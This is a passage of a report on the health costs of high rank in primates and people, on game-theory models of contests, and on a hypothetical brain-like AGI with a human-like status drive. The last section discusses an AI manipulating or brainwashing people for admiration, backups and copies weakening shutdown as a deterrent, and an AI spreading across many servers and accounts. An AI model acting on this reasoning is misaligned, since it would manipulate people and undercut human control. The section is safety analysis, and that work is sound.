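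The Harvard and Whitehall results could both reflect who gets promoted. Poor health in childhood can limit a person's schooling, and managers may pass over someone who is often ill or anxious. Literary Hub's *How Stress at Work Affects Your Body in Different Ways* notes more generally that anyone comparing chief executives with caretakers is also comparing their education, childhoods and diets.

Two studies from 2012 tried to separate the effect of promotion on health from the tendency of healthier people to be promoted, and their results conflict. In *The Effects of Promotions on Heart Disease*, Anderson and Marmot compared parts of the civil service that promoted people at different rates, for reasons largely unrelated to any one person's health. People developed less heart disease where promotion was faster, which suggests that promotion itself protects against it. In *Do People Become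 Healthier after Being Promoted?*, Boyce and Oswald followed British workers before and after a promotion. Healthier workers were more likely to be promoted, but their health did not improve afterwards, and in the private sector their psychological strain increased. Both could be right, since heart disease takes decades to develop and the strain of a new job may fade long before then.

Neither study suggests that rising to the upper ranks of an organisation wears people out physically. But Whitehall's top grade was a group of administrators in permanent posts. The effects may be different for a person in sole charge of a government or company, just as an alpha baboon's hormones differ from those of the males ranked just below him.

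### An experiment that assigned status

Knight (2017), in *Psychosocial and Endocrine Antecedents of Responses to Social-Evaluative Stress*, describes an experiment in which he and Pranjal Mehta assigned status at random to 118 students by making each a manager or a builder. They told the students that the roles were based on leadership skill and that each student would soon solve a building puzzle with a partner. The manager would direct the work, evaluate the builder and decide how to split a $10 bonus. The partner was the researchers' accomplice, and there was no puzzle.

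Before the supposed puzzle, each student had to give a five-minute speech about their qualifications for a job and then do five minutes of mental subtraction, while two evaluators watched with neutral faces. This procedure, the Trier Social Stress Test, is a standard way to raise cortisol in a laboratory. The researchers told some students that their role was fixed (a stable hierarchy) and others that it could change depending on how they performed (an unstable hierarchy).

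The table gives Knight's logarithmic averages as percentage changes from each student's starting level. Observers who did not know the students' roles scored the speeches from 1 to 8.

| Role | Cortisol just after the test | Cortisol 40 minutes later | Speech score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, fixed | +11% | −17% | 5.40 |
| Builder, fixed | +27% | +12% | 4.72 |
| Manager, could change | +52% | +34% | 5.26 |
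| Builder, could change | +26% | +5% | 5.23 |

Instability raised the managers' cortisol but had no effect on the builders', although everyone faced the same test. A change of roles could only hurt a manager and help a builder. Sapolsky found a similar asymmetry in baboons. High stress hormones were associated with reversals between a male and the rival ranked just below him, but not the one just above.

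It is less clear that high rank became more stressful than low rank. When roles could change, the managers' rise exceeded the builders' by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, but the standard errors give a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.03 to 0.41, which includes zero. It is safer to conclude that instability removed the advantage of high rank, as it did in Sapolsky's 1981 season. The reversal was clearer for testosterone, which rose more in managers than in builders when roles could change.

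Managers gave better speeches than builders when roles were fixed, but the two did equally well when roles could change, mainly because the builders improved. So although the threat of demotion raised the managers' cortisol, it didn't make them noticeably worse at the task.

Each group had fewer than 30 students, and chance alone would produce a combined effect of status and stability on cortisol this strong about 3 per cent of the time. The students also held their roles for only part of an afternoon, far too short for any harm to build up.

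### Do other experiments agree?

Scheepers and Knight, in *Neuroendocrine and Cardiovascular Responses to Shifting Status*, review related experiments, most of which measured responses of the heart and blood vessels instead of cortisol. During a demanding task, some people's blood vessels relax and their hearts pump more blood, a pattern that researchers call "challenge". In others, the vessels tighten and the heart pumps no more blood than before. Researchers call this pattern "threat", and it predicts worse health if it recurs.

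Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers ran an experiment much like Knight and Mehta's. High-status people showed the threat pattern when status could change, and low-status people showed it when status was fixed. Researchers found the same result when they assigned people to arbitrary groups and told them their group had done well or badly. These results support the idea that instability is harder on high-status people, but they do not replicate the cortisol finding.

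There is less evidence from real workplaces. One study found that managers who saw their hierarchy as unstable reported more stress, especially if they had dominant personalities. At the time of the review, nobody had measured hormones or heart responses in workplaces where people felt their rank was insecure.

Some stress tests have given different results. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* describes a study of students in a residential hall, in which those who rated their own status as high had the usual rise in cortisol and those who rated it as low hardly responded. Researchers found the same pattern in army recruits in boot camp, whose status they judged by asking fellow recruits. By contrast, *Early Adversity and Changes in Cortisol and Negative Affect* found larger rises in people of lower relative status, but only among those who suffered more hardship in childhood.

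The stability of the hierarchy might explain part of the disagreement, since recruits a few weeks into training are still working out who ranks where. A weak response could also reflect long-term strain.

### Influential men among the Tsimane

In rich countries, people of low rank usually have less money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of rank itself. The Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon, have little material wealth to compete over. No man can give another orders, and villagers criticise anyone who tries to dominate a meeting. Rank among Tsimane men therefore depends almost entirely on prestige.

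von Rueden, Trumble and colleagues (2014), in *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers*, studied 199 men in four villages. They showed men photographs of their neighbours and asked whose voice carried the most weight in community debates. Men with higher scores also tended to speak more at meetings.

The researchers had cortisol readings and full background data for 103 of the men. They measured cortisol in the first urine of the morning and corrected for specific gravity. After they adjusted for age, body mass and income, the most influential quarter of men had cortisol levels 0.51 standard deviations lower than the least influential quarter. They describe this difference as similar to the one Sherman and colleagues found at Harvard. However, Sherman and colleagues compared all leaders with all non-leaders, not just the two extremes, so cortisol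 is probably less strongly associated with influence than with leadership.

Influential men were involved in more disputes than other men, so a lack of conflict does not explain their low cortisol. Social support explains some of it. Influential men had more partners who shared food and work with them, and adjusting for this reduced the link between influence and cortisol by a third. When crops failed in one village, only men in the top quarter for influence reported getting help from outside their families. The researchers suggest that less influential men may also have had higher cortisol because they were short of energy, but they did not measure energy status.

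A man's odds of having a respiratory infection were 27 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in influence (95 per cent interval 1 to 46 per cent). Influence had no clear link with inflammation, gut parasites, skin infections or heart problems. Since the researchers tested so many outcomes, the result for respiratory infection could be due to chance. Among the chimpanzees at Kanyawara, by contrast, older males of high rank were more prone to respiratory disease.

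The study provided less evidence about stability, because the hierarchy barely changed. In the one village where researchers measured influence twice, scores four years apart correlated at 0.84. Among the 19 men who lost influence, those who lost the most had the highest cortisol afterwards. But across all the men in that village, changes in influence were unrelated to cortisol.

Income had the opposite association, although influential men also tended to earn more. The highest-earning quarter of men had cortisol levels 0.23 standard deviations higher than the lowest-earning quarter. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that men who earn money in town start comparing themselves with richer Bolivians, or that the money causes quarrels at home. Jud, Baettig and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Stress Is the Same*, note that high-earning men in a farming and foraging society in Papua New Guinea also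 have higher cortisol. In both places, a man's standing in the village and in the cash economy may affect him differently.

Low morning cortisol is not always a good sign. Jud and colleagues measured cortisol in 129 Tsimane adults, and those who rated their health as better tended to have higher levels on waking and a steeper fall during the day. The estimates were very uncertain, with only about a two-in-three chance that better self-rated health goes with higher waking levels. The link between status and cortisol is not universal. Urlacher and colleagues list several small-scale societies in which low-status people had more cortisol, but researchers found no such link among Tanzanian hunter-gatherer women.

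### Heads of government and the candidates who lost

Deaths are a more direct measure of harm than cortisol, and historical records let researchers study them in national leaders. In *Do Heads of Government Age More Quickly?*, Olenski, Abola and Jena (2015) compared 279 elected leaders from 17 countries with 261 runners-up who never held the office, using elections as far back as 1722. Runners-up are a better comparison group than the general public because they too were ambitious, well connected and fit enough to run a national campaign. Politicians also tend to be richer and better educated than average, so they would probably outlive the general public regardless of how the job affected their health.

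Among candidates who had died, leaders had lived an average of 13.4 years after their last election and runners-up 17.8. Part of this 4.4-year gap came from differences in age, and adjusting for the life expectancy of people of the same age and sex reduced it to 2.7 years, with a 95 per cent range of 0.6 to 4.8. When the researchers included candidates who were still alive, leaders had a 23 per cent higher risk of death at any given time, with a range from zero to 52 per cent. This estimate, like the one for earlier death among high-ranking male baboons in Amboseli, is only just distinguishable from no effect. But voters are unlikely to prefer the sicker candidate, so any bias from who wins probably makes the harm from holding office look smaller than it is.

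Olshansky (2011), in *Aging of US Presidents*, tested the popular belief that presidents age twice as fast in office, and his results seem to contradict it. He predicted each president's lifespan from figures for men of the same age. Of the 34 presidents who had died of natural causes, 23 had lived longer than predicted.

The two results are compatible. Most presidents were wealthy and had access to the best doctors of their time, so they should easily outlive the average man, but they might have lived longer still if they had lost their elections. Olshansky's comparison also leaves out assassination, the most direct danger of the office, which had killed four of the 43 men who had been president by then, or about 9 per cent.

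Close elections offer a fairer comparison, because a few votes could have changed the winner. Borgschulte and Vogler (2019), in *Run for Your Life?*, compared narrow winners and losers of elections for US governor and other political offices, and found that the winners lived over a year longer. Barfort, Klemmensen and Larsen (2020), in *Longevity Returns to Political Office*, used the same method for governors alone and estimated a benefit of 5 to 10 years. That is close to the benefit of never having smoked, which is hard to believe of a single job, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

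Winning office may therefore lengthen the lives of governors but shorten those of heads of government. This may be because governors gain much of the income, standing and connections of high office but face fewer crises. Alternatively, the heads of government may have differed from their runners-up in ways that Olenski and colleagues could not measure. Too few people have led a country after a very close election to show which explanation is right.

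### Chief executives under pressure

Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues (2021), in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death*, compared chief executives only with one another, which largely avoids the question of who becomes a leader. They collected dates of birth and death for about 1,600 heads of large American companies and looked at what happened when the job became more secure or harder.

Chief executives' jobs became more secure when US states passed laws against hostile takeovers, mostly in the 1980s. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces the chief executive. Each law covered companies legally registered in that state, and a company's place of registration had nothing to do with its chief executive's health. Executives protected by these laws lived about two years longer. Each year of protection lowered their risk of death by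 4 to 5 per cent. Since an adult's risk of death rises by roughly 9 per cent with each year of age, four years of protection would give an executive the risk of someone about two years younger.

Protected executives also stayed in the job longer and were paid no less. The benefit seems to come from security, because the extra years in office should have harmed them if the work itself shortened lives. However, protected executives may also have worked less hard.

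Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues found that chief executives who went through an industry-wide collapse in share prices, which made their job harder, lived about 1.1 years less than those who did not. They studied industry-wide crises because a crisis in one company might be the fault of its chief executive, perhaps one whose health was already failing.

The researchers also looked for visible ageing, using software to estimate chief executives' ages from photographs of their faces taken before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Over the next decade, executives whose industries had been hit hard came to look about a year older than the others. This is weaker evidence than the deaths, because a tired or heavier face can look older without any lasting damage, but it is consistent with them.

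These findings are among the clearest signs in any primate that insecurity in a high-ranking position shortens life. *Social instability is associated with an elevated stress response* found no such effect across vertebrates, but few animal studies have death records as complete as those for chief executives, so the animal studies could easily have missed a difference of a year or two. The executives' records cannot show whether running a company is worse for a person than not running one.

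### Whether high rank costs people anything on balance

For most people, higher rank brings better health, or at least no worse. The senior civil servants, the Harvard leaders and the influential Tsimane men all did better than those below them, though some of their advantage probably preceded their rise and helped cause it. The evidence of harm comes from people in sole charge of a country or a large company, and even for them the harm amounts to one to three years of life.

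Money is associated with a much larger difference. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (Chetty et al., 2016) found that the richest 1 per cent of American men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. Poor health also lowers income, so money does not cause the whole gap. Still, someone who rises from poverty to lead a country will probably live longer as a result, whereas someone who was already rich may not. Most runners-up for national office were also rich, which is why researchers find that leaders live shorter lives than runners-up but not shorter lives than the public.

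Human leaders can delegate to staff much of the physical effort that wears down an alpha baboon, who has to guard females himself. The Harvard results fit this, since leaders felt more in control when they had many people below them, but not when they had to manage many people themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff protect a leader's health, though, and staff cannot remove the threat of losing the position.

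The threat of losing the position seems to be the most harmful part of a leader's job. Cortisol rose most in students who might lose the manager's role, and chief executives lived longer when the law protected them from takeovers. Crises add to the harm, but authority over others does not seem to be harmful by itself.

Little evidence suggests that these costs make people compete less for high office. In Olenski and colleagues' study, the leaders who had died did so an average of 13 years after their last election, too late for the lost years to affect how hard they had campaigned. A hostile takeover, by contrast, can end a chief executive's tenure immediately, regardless of their health.

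## Models of contests: what happens when fighting gets cheaper

Researchers can't test whether wild baboons would fight more if their teeth were blunted. In the closest experiment, researchers gave captive macaques propranolol, which prevented a harm that the animals could not feel. Biologists and economists have instead used game theory to work out how competitors should behave when the harm or effort involved in fighting changes.

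These models measure prizes and losses on one scale. For animals the unit is offspring, since natural selection favours traits that leave more of them. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, used a contest over rank as one example. The prize is the extra offspring that come with higher rank, and the losses are the energy spent and the risk taken in the contest.

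### Hawks and Doves

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs C. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. A Hawk therefore earns (V − pC)/2 more than a Dove, which is positive when p is below V/C and negative when p is above it. When C exceeds V, the share of Hawks settles at V/C. When V exceeds C, Hawks always do better and the whole population becomes Hawks. Biologists call this kind of outcome an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can spread once most animals have adopted it. In a stable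 mix, some animals can always fight while others never do, or each animal can fight some of the time.

Two Hawks meet in p² of all contests, and one of them gets hurt, so the average injury cost per contestant is p²C/2. With a prize of 4, the results are:

| Injury cost (C) | Hawks | Contests that become fights | Injury cost per contestant | Net gain per contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
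| 5 | 80% | 64% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 |

Halving the severity of an injury (C) from 10 to 5 quadruples the number of fights, so the total harm doubles. Harm begins to fall only once every contest is a fight, and C would have to drop below 1.6 before the animals suffered less than they did at 10. Severe injury limits competition in this model mostly by preventing fights.

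Many people credit this game to *The logic of animal conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price 1973), but *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara 2023) points out that the 1973 model was different. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous act had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious injury. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a "Mouse", which fled at the first sign of danger, averaged 19.5. The stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous. Other researchers soon questioned whether the numbers supported that result.

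The simulation also revealed an advantage of striking first that the simpler game misses. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that if each dangerous act had a 90 per cent chance of causing injury, Hawk would become stable, because an animal that struck first would usually disable its rival before the rival could hit back. Greater danger therefore restrains fighting only if the victim has a chance to retaliate or escape.

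### When animals should fight to the death

An injury reduces an animal's later reproduction, so C depends on how many offspring the animal could still have as well as on its rival's weapons. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would be the best strategy in a species whose members fight only once in their lives and whose reproduction depends entirely on that fight. Retreating unhurt would then be as bad as a serious injury.

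Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, developed this idea in a model where rivals learn about each other's strength as they fight, and a fight ends when one gives up or dies. They found that the value of the prize relative to the value of the future was an important influence. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the prize is worth V offspring, and an animal that retreats can expect F offspring later. An animal that fights on wins with probability w and otherwise dies. Retreating is worth F and fighting is worth w(V + F), so fighting is better when wV is greater than (1 − w)F. Evenly matched rivals should therefore fight if V is greater than F, while an animal with one chance in ten of winning should fight only if V is greater than 9F. If F is zero, even the weakest animal has nothing to gain by retreating.

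Fatal fights are rare and occur mostly where the theory predicts. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, even though they are probably relatives. Male fig wasps fight dangerously inside the fig where they emerge, and Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species in which injuries were worse where fewer females emerged. Female fig wasps, which also fight, live for only a day or two and rarely leave the first fig they enter, according to The Conversation's *Every time a fig is born there is a wasp massacre*. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* describes a worm whose males kill one another inside the dead insect where they develop.

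Primates usually have more to lose in a fight than honeybee queens, which cannot try again after a defeat. A young male baboon who backs down can challenge again next month, so he should retreat from a stronger rival. White-faced capuchins may be closer to the conditions that favor fatal fighting, since an alpha can father nearly all the young for years. Even so, a capuchin that loses may live to try again elsewhere.

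### Paying by persisting

When losing a fight causes no injury (C = 0), the Hawk-Dove game predicts that every animal will fight and half will win. Since neither of two Hawks can hurt the other, something else has to make one of them stop. Maynard Smith and Price proposed that the winner is whichever rival is prepared to continue longer, a contest now known as the war of attrition.

Each rival chooses the most it will spend, in time, energy or lost opportunities. The contest ends when the one with the lower limit quits, and by then both have spent that amount. No fixed limit is stable. If every animal quit after spending 1 unit, one that held on slightly longer would win every time. If every animal's limit were above half the value of the prize, they would on average spend more than they gained, and one that quit immediately would do better.

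In the stable solution, each rival sets a limit on how much it will spend and chooses that limit at random. If an opponent has a chance d/V of quitting for each small extra amount d that both spend, staying in means spending d for an expected gain of V × d/V, which is also d. Because the two are always equal, no limit does better than any other. Limits chosen this way follow an exponential distribution, p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V), with an average of V. The contest ends at the lower of the two limits, which averages V/2, so each rival spends V/2 on average. Each also wins V half the time, so its average net gain is zero.

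This result does not depend on how much a rival spends per minute of displaying. With a prize worth 4 units, each rival spends 2 on average. The average contest therefore lasts two minutes if a minute of displaying uses 1 unit, and twenty minutes if it uses a tenth of a unit. Lowering the rate makes contests longer but does not change the average total each rival spends. If displaying used nothing, contests would never end. In about 14 per cent of contests, each rival spends more than the prize is worth.

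Animals do lose less through fighting when the stakes are smaller. Maynard Smith stressed that V is the difference between winning and losing, not the whole value of what the winner gets. A bird that loses a territory may find another that is nearly as good, so the first was hardly worth fighting for. Similarly, animals should lose less through fights over rank where the second-ranking animal does almost as well as the alpha.

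Maynard Smith found some support for the model in a study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the winner until near the end, as expected if neither fish gains by revealing when it will quit.

Rivals could avoid a prolonged contest by following a convention, such as letting the first to arrive win. Maynard Smith showed that such a convention can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight, provided the first arrival would persist beyond V if challenged. Each animal then gains V/2 on average instead of nothing. In an experiment he cites, a male hamadryas baboon watched another male spend 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female and then did not challenge him for her. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with a second female, the other male did not challenge him either.

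Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that selection will not favour respect for a convention that always makes the same animal lose, if winning contests matters greatly for reproduction. Rank would be such a convention, so a low-ranking male should yield because he would probably lose a fight, not merely because of his rank. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* reaches a similar result for the war of attrition. When rivals differ in fighting ability or in how much the prize is worth to them, the one who is weaker or has less to gain usually retreats.

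### Paying by effort, with unequal rivals

In the war of attrition, the more persistent rival always wins, but in many contests, such as election campaigns or lobbying for a contract, more effort only improves the odds. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests as a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If two rivals make efforts x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Each unit of effort costs the first rival c₁ and the second c₂, whoever wins.

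The first rival should add effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens when V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁. The same condition for the second rival is V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂ makes their left sides identical, so c₁x₁ = c₂x₂. Both rivals therefore bear the same total cost, but the one with the lower cost per unit exerts more effort. The first rival's chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and each rival's total cost is V times the product of the two rivals' chances of winning.

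| Weaker rival's unit cost, if the stronger's is 1 | Stronger rival wins | Each spends | Stronger rival's net gain | Weaker rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 2 | 67% | 0.22V | 0.44V | 0.11V |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09V | 0.81V | 0.01V |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01V | 0.98V | Almost 0 |

Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value (V/4), regardless of the resources each unit of effort requires. If effort requires a tenth of the resources for both, both make ten times as much of it, and neither gains. Equal rivals would therefore still spend resources on competing if they could not be injured, and the same calculation applies to rivals without bodies. A large advantage removes most of this spending because the weaker rival has little reason to try, but a competitor only twice as efficient as its rival spends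 just a ninth less than it would against an equal.

By the same formula, a competitor gains more from competing than from tossing a coin for the prize if the rival's effort costs more than about 2.4 times as much as its own. Two equally matched competitors would both do better with the coin toss.

A low-cost competitor keeps its advantage only until an equally low-cost rival arrives. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, show that when three rivals value a prize equally, the one with the highest unit cost drops out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two. Suppose a competitor with a unit cost of 1 faces a rival with a unit cost of 9 for a prize worth V, and a newcomer with a unit cost of 1 joins them. The old rival drops out, since 9 is more than 1 + 1. The established competitor now spends 0.25V instead of 0.09V, and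 its net gain falls from 0.81V to 0.25V. As more equals join, their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize, reaching 90 per cent of it when there are ten.

This may partly explain why instability is hard on high-ranking animals and people. An alpha far stronger than the others can hold his place with little effort, but a close match is demanding for both sides. Moore et al. (2008) describe the same prediction for animals that assess each other before fighting, with the most demanding contests between evenly matched rivals. This prediction also fits Sapolsky's finding that male baboons had high stress hormone levels when they were losing to the males ranked just below them.

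Valuing the prize more has some of the same effect as being stronger. A competitor that values the prize nine times as much as its rival also wins 90 per cent of the time, but it puts in nine times as much effort as the rival to do so. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) note that economists usually expect such differences in valuation to reduce the waste in a contest. They do reduce it compared with a contest in which both sides value the prize as much as the keener one does. But if two competitors start out equal and one comes to value the prize more, their total effort rises.

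### Fixed prizes, lone rivals and single meetings

All three models treat the value of winning, V, as fixed, but it depends partly on how everyone else competes. An animal that retreats today can compete again later, but that chance is worth less if its later rivals will all fight hard. Less harmful injuries could therefore change V as well as C, and the Hawk-Dove table shows only the effect of changing C.

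The models also leave out alliances. The four chimpanzees who killed the alpha Pimu faced little danger from him, whereas two Hawks face equal danger from each other. Corchón covers contests between groups whose members all benefit from a win. If each member's unit cost of effort is constant, a larger group makes no more effort in total than a smaller one, because members leave the work to each other. But these groups are fixed in advance, while much of chimpanzee politics is about who will side with whom.

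Maynard Smith acknowledged that his model ignored earlier contests between the same opponents. This is a serious gap for the study of rank, which exists because animals remember who beat them. Settling a relationship once could spare both animals many later contests. But the first contest would then decide who gets the later prizes too, so rivals should be willing to put more effort into it.

In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) simulated groups of eight animals that met repeatedly and learned from each encounter whom to challenge and whom to avoid. The way the animals learned evolved over thousands of generations. Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, so most of the damage came early in the season. Fighting generally did more harm when the top ranks took a larger share of reproduction.

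In this model, damage weakened an animal in later fights and raised its risk of death. Because either effect could limit the amount of fighting, removing only one may change behaviour less than the Hawk-Dove game implies.

In these simulations, fighting burdened low- and middle-ranking animals more than alphas. This result agrees with the injury records from Amboseli, where middle-ranking males were hurt most often, but not with the high stress hormone levels and apparent shortage of energy observed in alphas. The simulated animals fought only over rank and never had to guard mates.

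## An artificial agent with a human-like status drive and no body

Some AI safety researchers want to copy parts of the human motivation system into a machine. If those parts included status-seeking, the machine would want people to admire it, but it could not get clogged arteries, be wounded or miss meals. It might therefore compete with less restraint than a person. How much less depends on whether the costs of high rank have counterparts in software, and whether those costs restrain primates and people at all.

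### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, works on the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation algorithms would resemble those of the human brain. He assumes that somebody will eventually build one, and asks what its builders should make it want.

In Byrnes's account, the brain learns by reinforcement, coming to favour the thoughts and actions that its reward function counts as rewarding. The human reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and contains dozens of other innate drives. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked, and Byrnes considers this choice by far the best opportunity to make such a system safe. Since the human reward function sometimes produces kind and principled people, he proposes to work out how its social part operates, edit it, and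 install the edited version in the AGI.

Byrnes considers two components most important. Sympathy Reward makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire feel good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. Imagining their reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes suspects that some people think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

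Status-seeking follows from Approval Reward in a few steps. If a woman brings a friend good news and the friend is delighted with her, the woman's brain rewards her. People who already like her are pleased to see her even when she brings no news, so she learns that popularity is a steady source of the same reward and starts to want it. By similar steps, Approval Reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, follow their friends' norms and take pride in themselves. Byrnes doubts that genes could directly build in a desire for status. Status is an abstract concept that each brain has to learn, and innate circuits have no way to pick it out from everything else the brain has learned.

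Approval Reward explains the wish for admiration, which leads to prestige. Dominance may come from a different innate drive, to feel feared, which Byrnes suggests people also have in *Social status part 2/2*. He sees no use for this drive in an AGI. He also gives a reason to lead that requires no social drive, which is that whoever leads gets their own way, whether they want pizza or an interesting conversation. An AGI with no interest in status would still have this reason.

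The theory is speculative. As Byrnes acknowledges, neuroscientists have not yet identified some of the groups of neurons that it requires.

### Admiration and unequal power

Byrnes does not want to copy all human instincts into an AGI. He would leave out spite, and he lists status-seeking, teenage angst and bloodlust among the traits an AGI would probably be better without. Removing status-seeking may be difficult, however, because it and pride in good conduct both come from Approval Reward. He also warns that human instincts have always developed in a human body and culture, and at human speed, so the same drives might lead a machine to behave quite differently.

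His main worry about admiration concerns power, and he presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligent agent that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. People are honest partly because someone might catch them lying, but a far more capable agent could make plans that nobody had any real chance of discovering. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among individuals of similar power, who can catch and shame one another.

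The optimist replies that people also take pride in their own conduct, even when it makes them unpopular. Some try to act in ways that a fictional character would respect, and they can't win that respect by manipulating the character. Byrnes says he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he is comfortable annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right. He thinks this kind of pride can grow from an innate pleasure in understanding things. That seems to him a safer basis than a wish for a particular person's approval, which an agent could satisfy by lying.

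The pessimist points out that people often start behaving badly or erratically when they have unchecked power or are isolated. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly humble, though one leader is weak evidence. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive extreme differences in power but would not arise automatically.

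### From a missing body to a missing limit

The warning about bodies suggests that a machine given a human-like status drive would lack a limit that restrains people and animals. Competing for status can wound a primate, damage its health and leave it short of energy. Those costs come from having a living body, whereas the drive comes from the animal's reward function, so copying the drive into a machine would not copy the costs.

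Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The account of the drive and the general warning come from Byrnes, and the evidence on costs comes from biologists. This report reconstructs the link between the two, as well as most of the comparison with software that follows. That comparison relies on reasoning about how computers work because there are hardly any experiments.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because removing a cost affects competition only if the cost was limiting it. Male macaques given propranolol had less artery damage than untreated males, but they competed just as before.

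The argument is stronger if it rests on competing needs instead of damage. A man seeking a promotion still gets hungry, tired and frightened, and each of these can interrupt his efforts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes balancing several objectives as a basic ability of all animals and one of the hardest things for AI. Developers usually combine the objectives into a single score with fixed weights, and nothing in the process selects for systems that balance them well. If programmers gave an agent Approval Reward but not hunger, pain or fatigue, it would have fewer reasons to stop seeking approval.

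### Five costs and their counterparts

The table gives the nearest equivalent in software for each of the main costs.

| Cost in primates | Nearest counterpart | Does it rise with rank? | Effect of copies and backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from stress hormones | Harmful changes in an agent that keeps learning | Perhaps, if high rank brings more conflict | A backup reverses them but loses recent learning |
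| Wounds and death | Loss of access, deletion, shutdown | Probably, if power attracts opposition | Much weaker, if the agent values its copies |
| Lost food energy | Computing time and money | Spending may rise, but so may income | Each copy adds to the bill |
| Divided time and attention | Limited computing time, and admirers' limited attention | Less of a problem for an agent that can afford copies | Copies work in parallel but share one audience |
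| Constant challenge | Rival agents, and people who want control | Yes, when rivals are close in ability | Copies can become rivals |

Running a program does not wear it out. The chips it runs on can fail, but high status does not make them fail sooner, and the agent can move to another machine. A brain-like AGI would keep learning while in use, though, so a long struggle for status might change it for the worse, such as by teaching it to treat every newcomer as a threat. Its owners could restore an earlier version, but this would also erase what it had learned about its rivals. Being free of hormone damage probably would not make the agent much less restrained in pursuing status, since this damage mostly builds up unnoticed in primates.

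Wounds matter more because animals can see the danger and back down. Chimpanzees at Taï attacked each other less when ranks were uncertain, possibly for this reason. The closest equivalent for software is shutdown. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley expect people to shut down AIs that use money or computing power suspiciously, and expect the threat of shutdown to deter cautious AIs.

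Backups weaken this deterrent. In the simple model of fights to the death, an animal should fight when wV is greater than (1 − w)F, where V is the prize, F is its future if it retreats and w is its chance of winning. If a backup would preserve a share b of an agent's future, the agent should fight when wV is greater than (1 − w)(1 − b)F. A backup that preserves 90 per cent therefore cuts the prize needed to justify a fight to a tenth of its former size. An agent facing an equal rival should then fight for a prize worth just over a tenth of its future, and one with a 10 per cent chance of winning should fight for a prize worth just over 0.9 times its future.

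A backup helps only if the agent cares what happens to the backup. MacAskill and Thornley consider copies that value money going to another copy as much as money for themselves, and, at the other extreme, copies that don't value it at all. An agent that wants people to admire this particular copy likewise gains nothing from another copy's fame, so b is zero and shutdown is as final as death. People could also delete the backups, or cut off the agent's access to the accounts and machines that gave it power. If the agent were powerful, more people would have a reason to do this together, much as four males joined forces against the chimpanzee Pimu. But they might also depend on the agent too much to switch it off.

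High rank may affect an artificial agent's energy supply in the opposite way from a baboon's. An alpha male in Amboseli loses feeding time when he guards a female, and he cannot have another male guard her for him. Computing costs money, but a successful agent can earn more, buy more computing time and save the rest. High rank could make this expense easier to bear, as it does for human leaders who have staff. In the standard models of contests, however, equal rivals spend the same share of the prize's value whatever each unit of effort costs, so less expensive effort does not make the contest less expensive.

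A baboon cannot dig up roots and follow a female at the same time, but an AI with many copies could compete in many places at once. Byrnes imagines one that runs 100 copies on 100 servers, paid for from 100 separate bank accounts. Its human admirers would still have limited time, so to gain more of their admiration it would have to take attention away from someone else or, as the pessimist fears, change the people. If its reward function also counted approval from other AIs, it could create as many admirers as it could afford to run. Byrnes is inclined to prevent this by making an AGI's social drives respond specifically to people.

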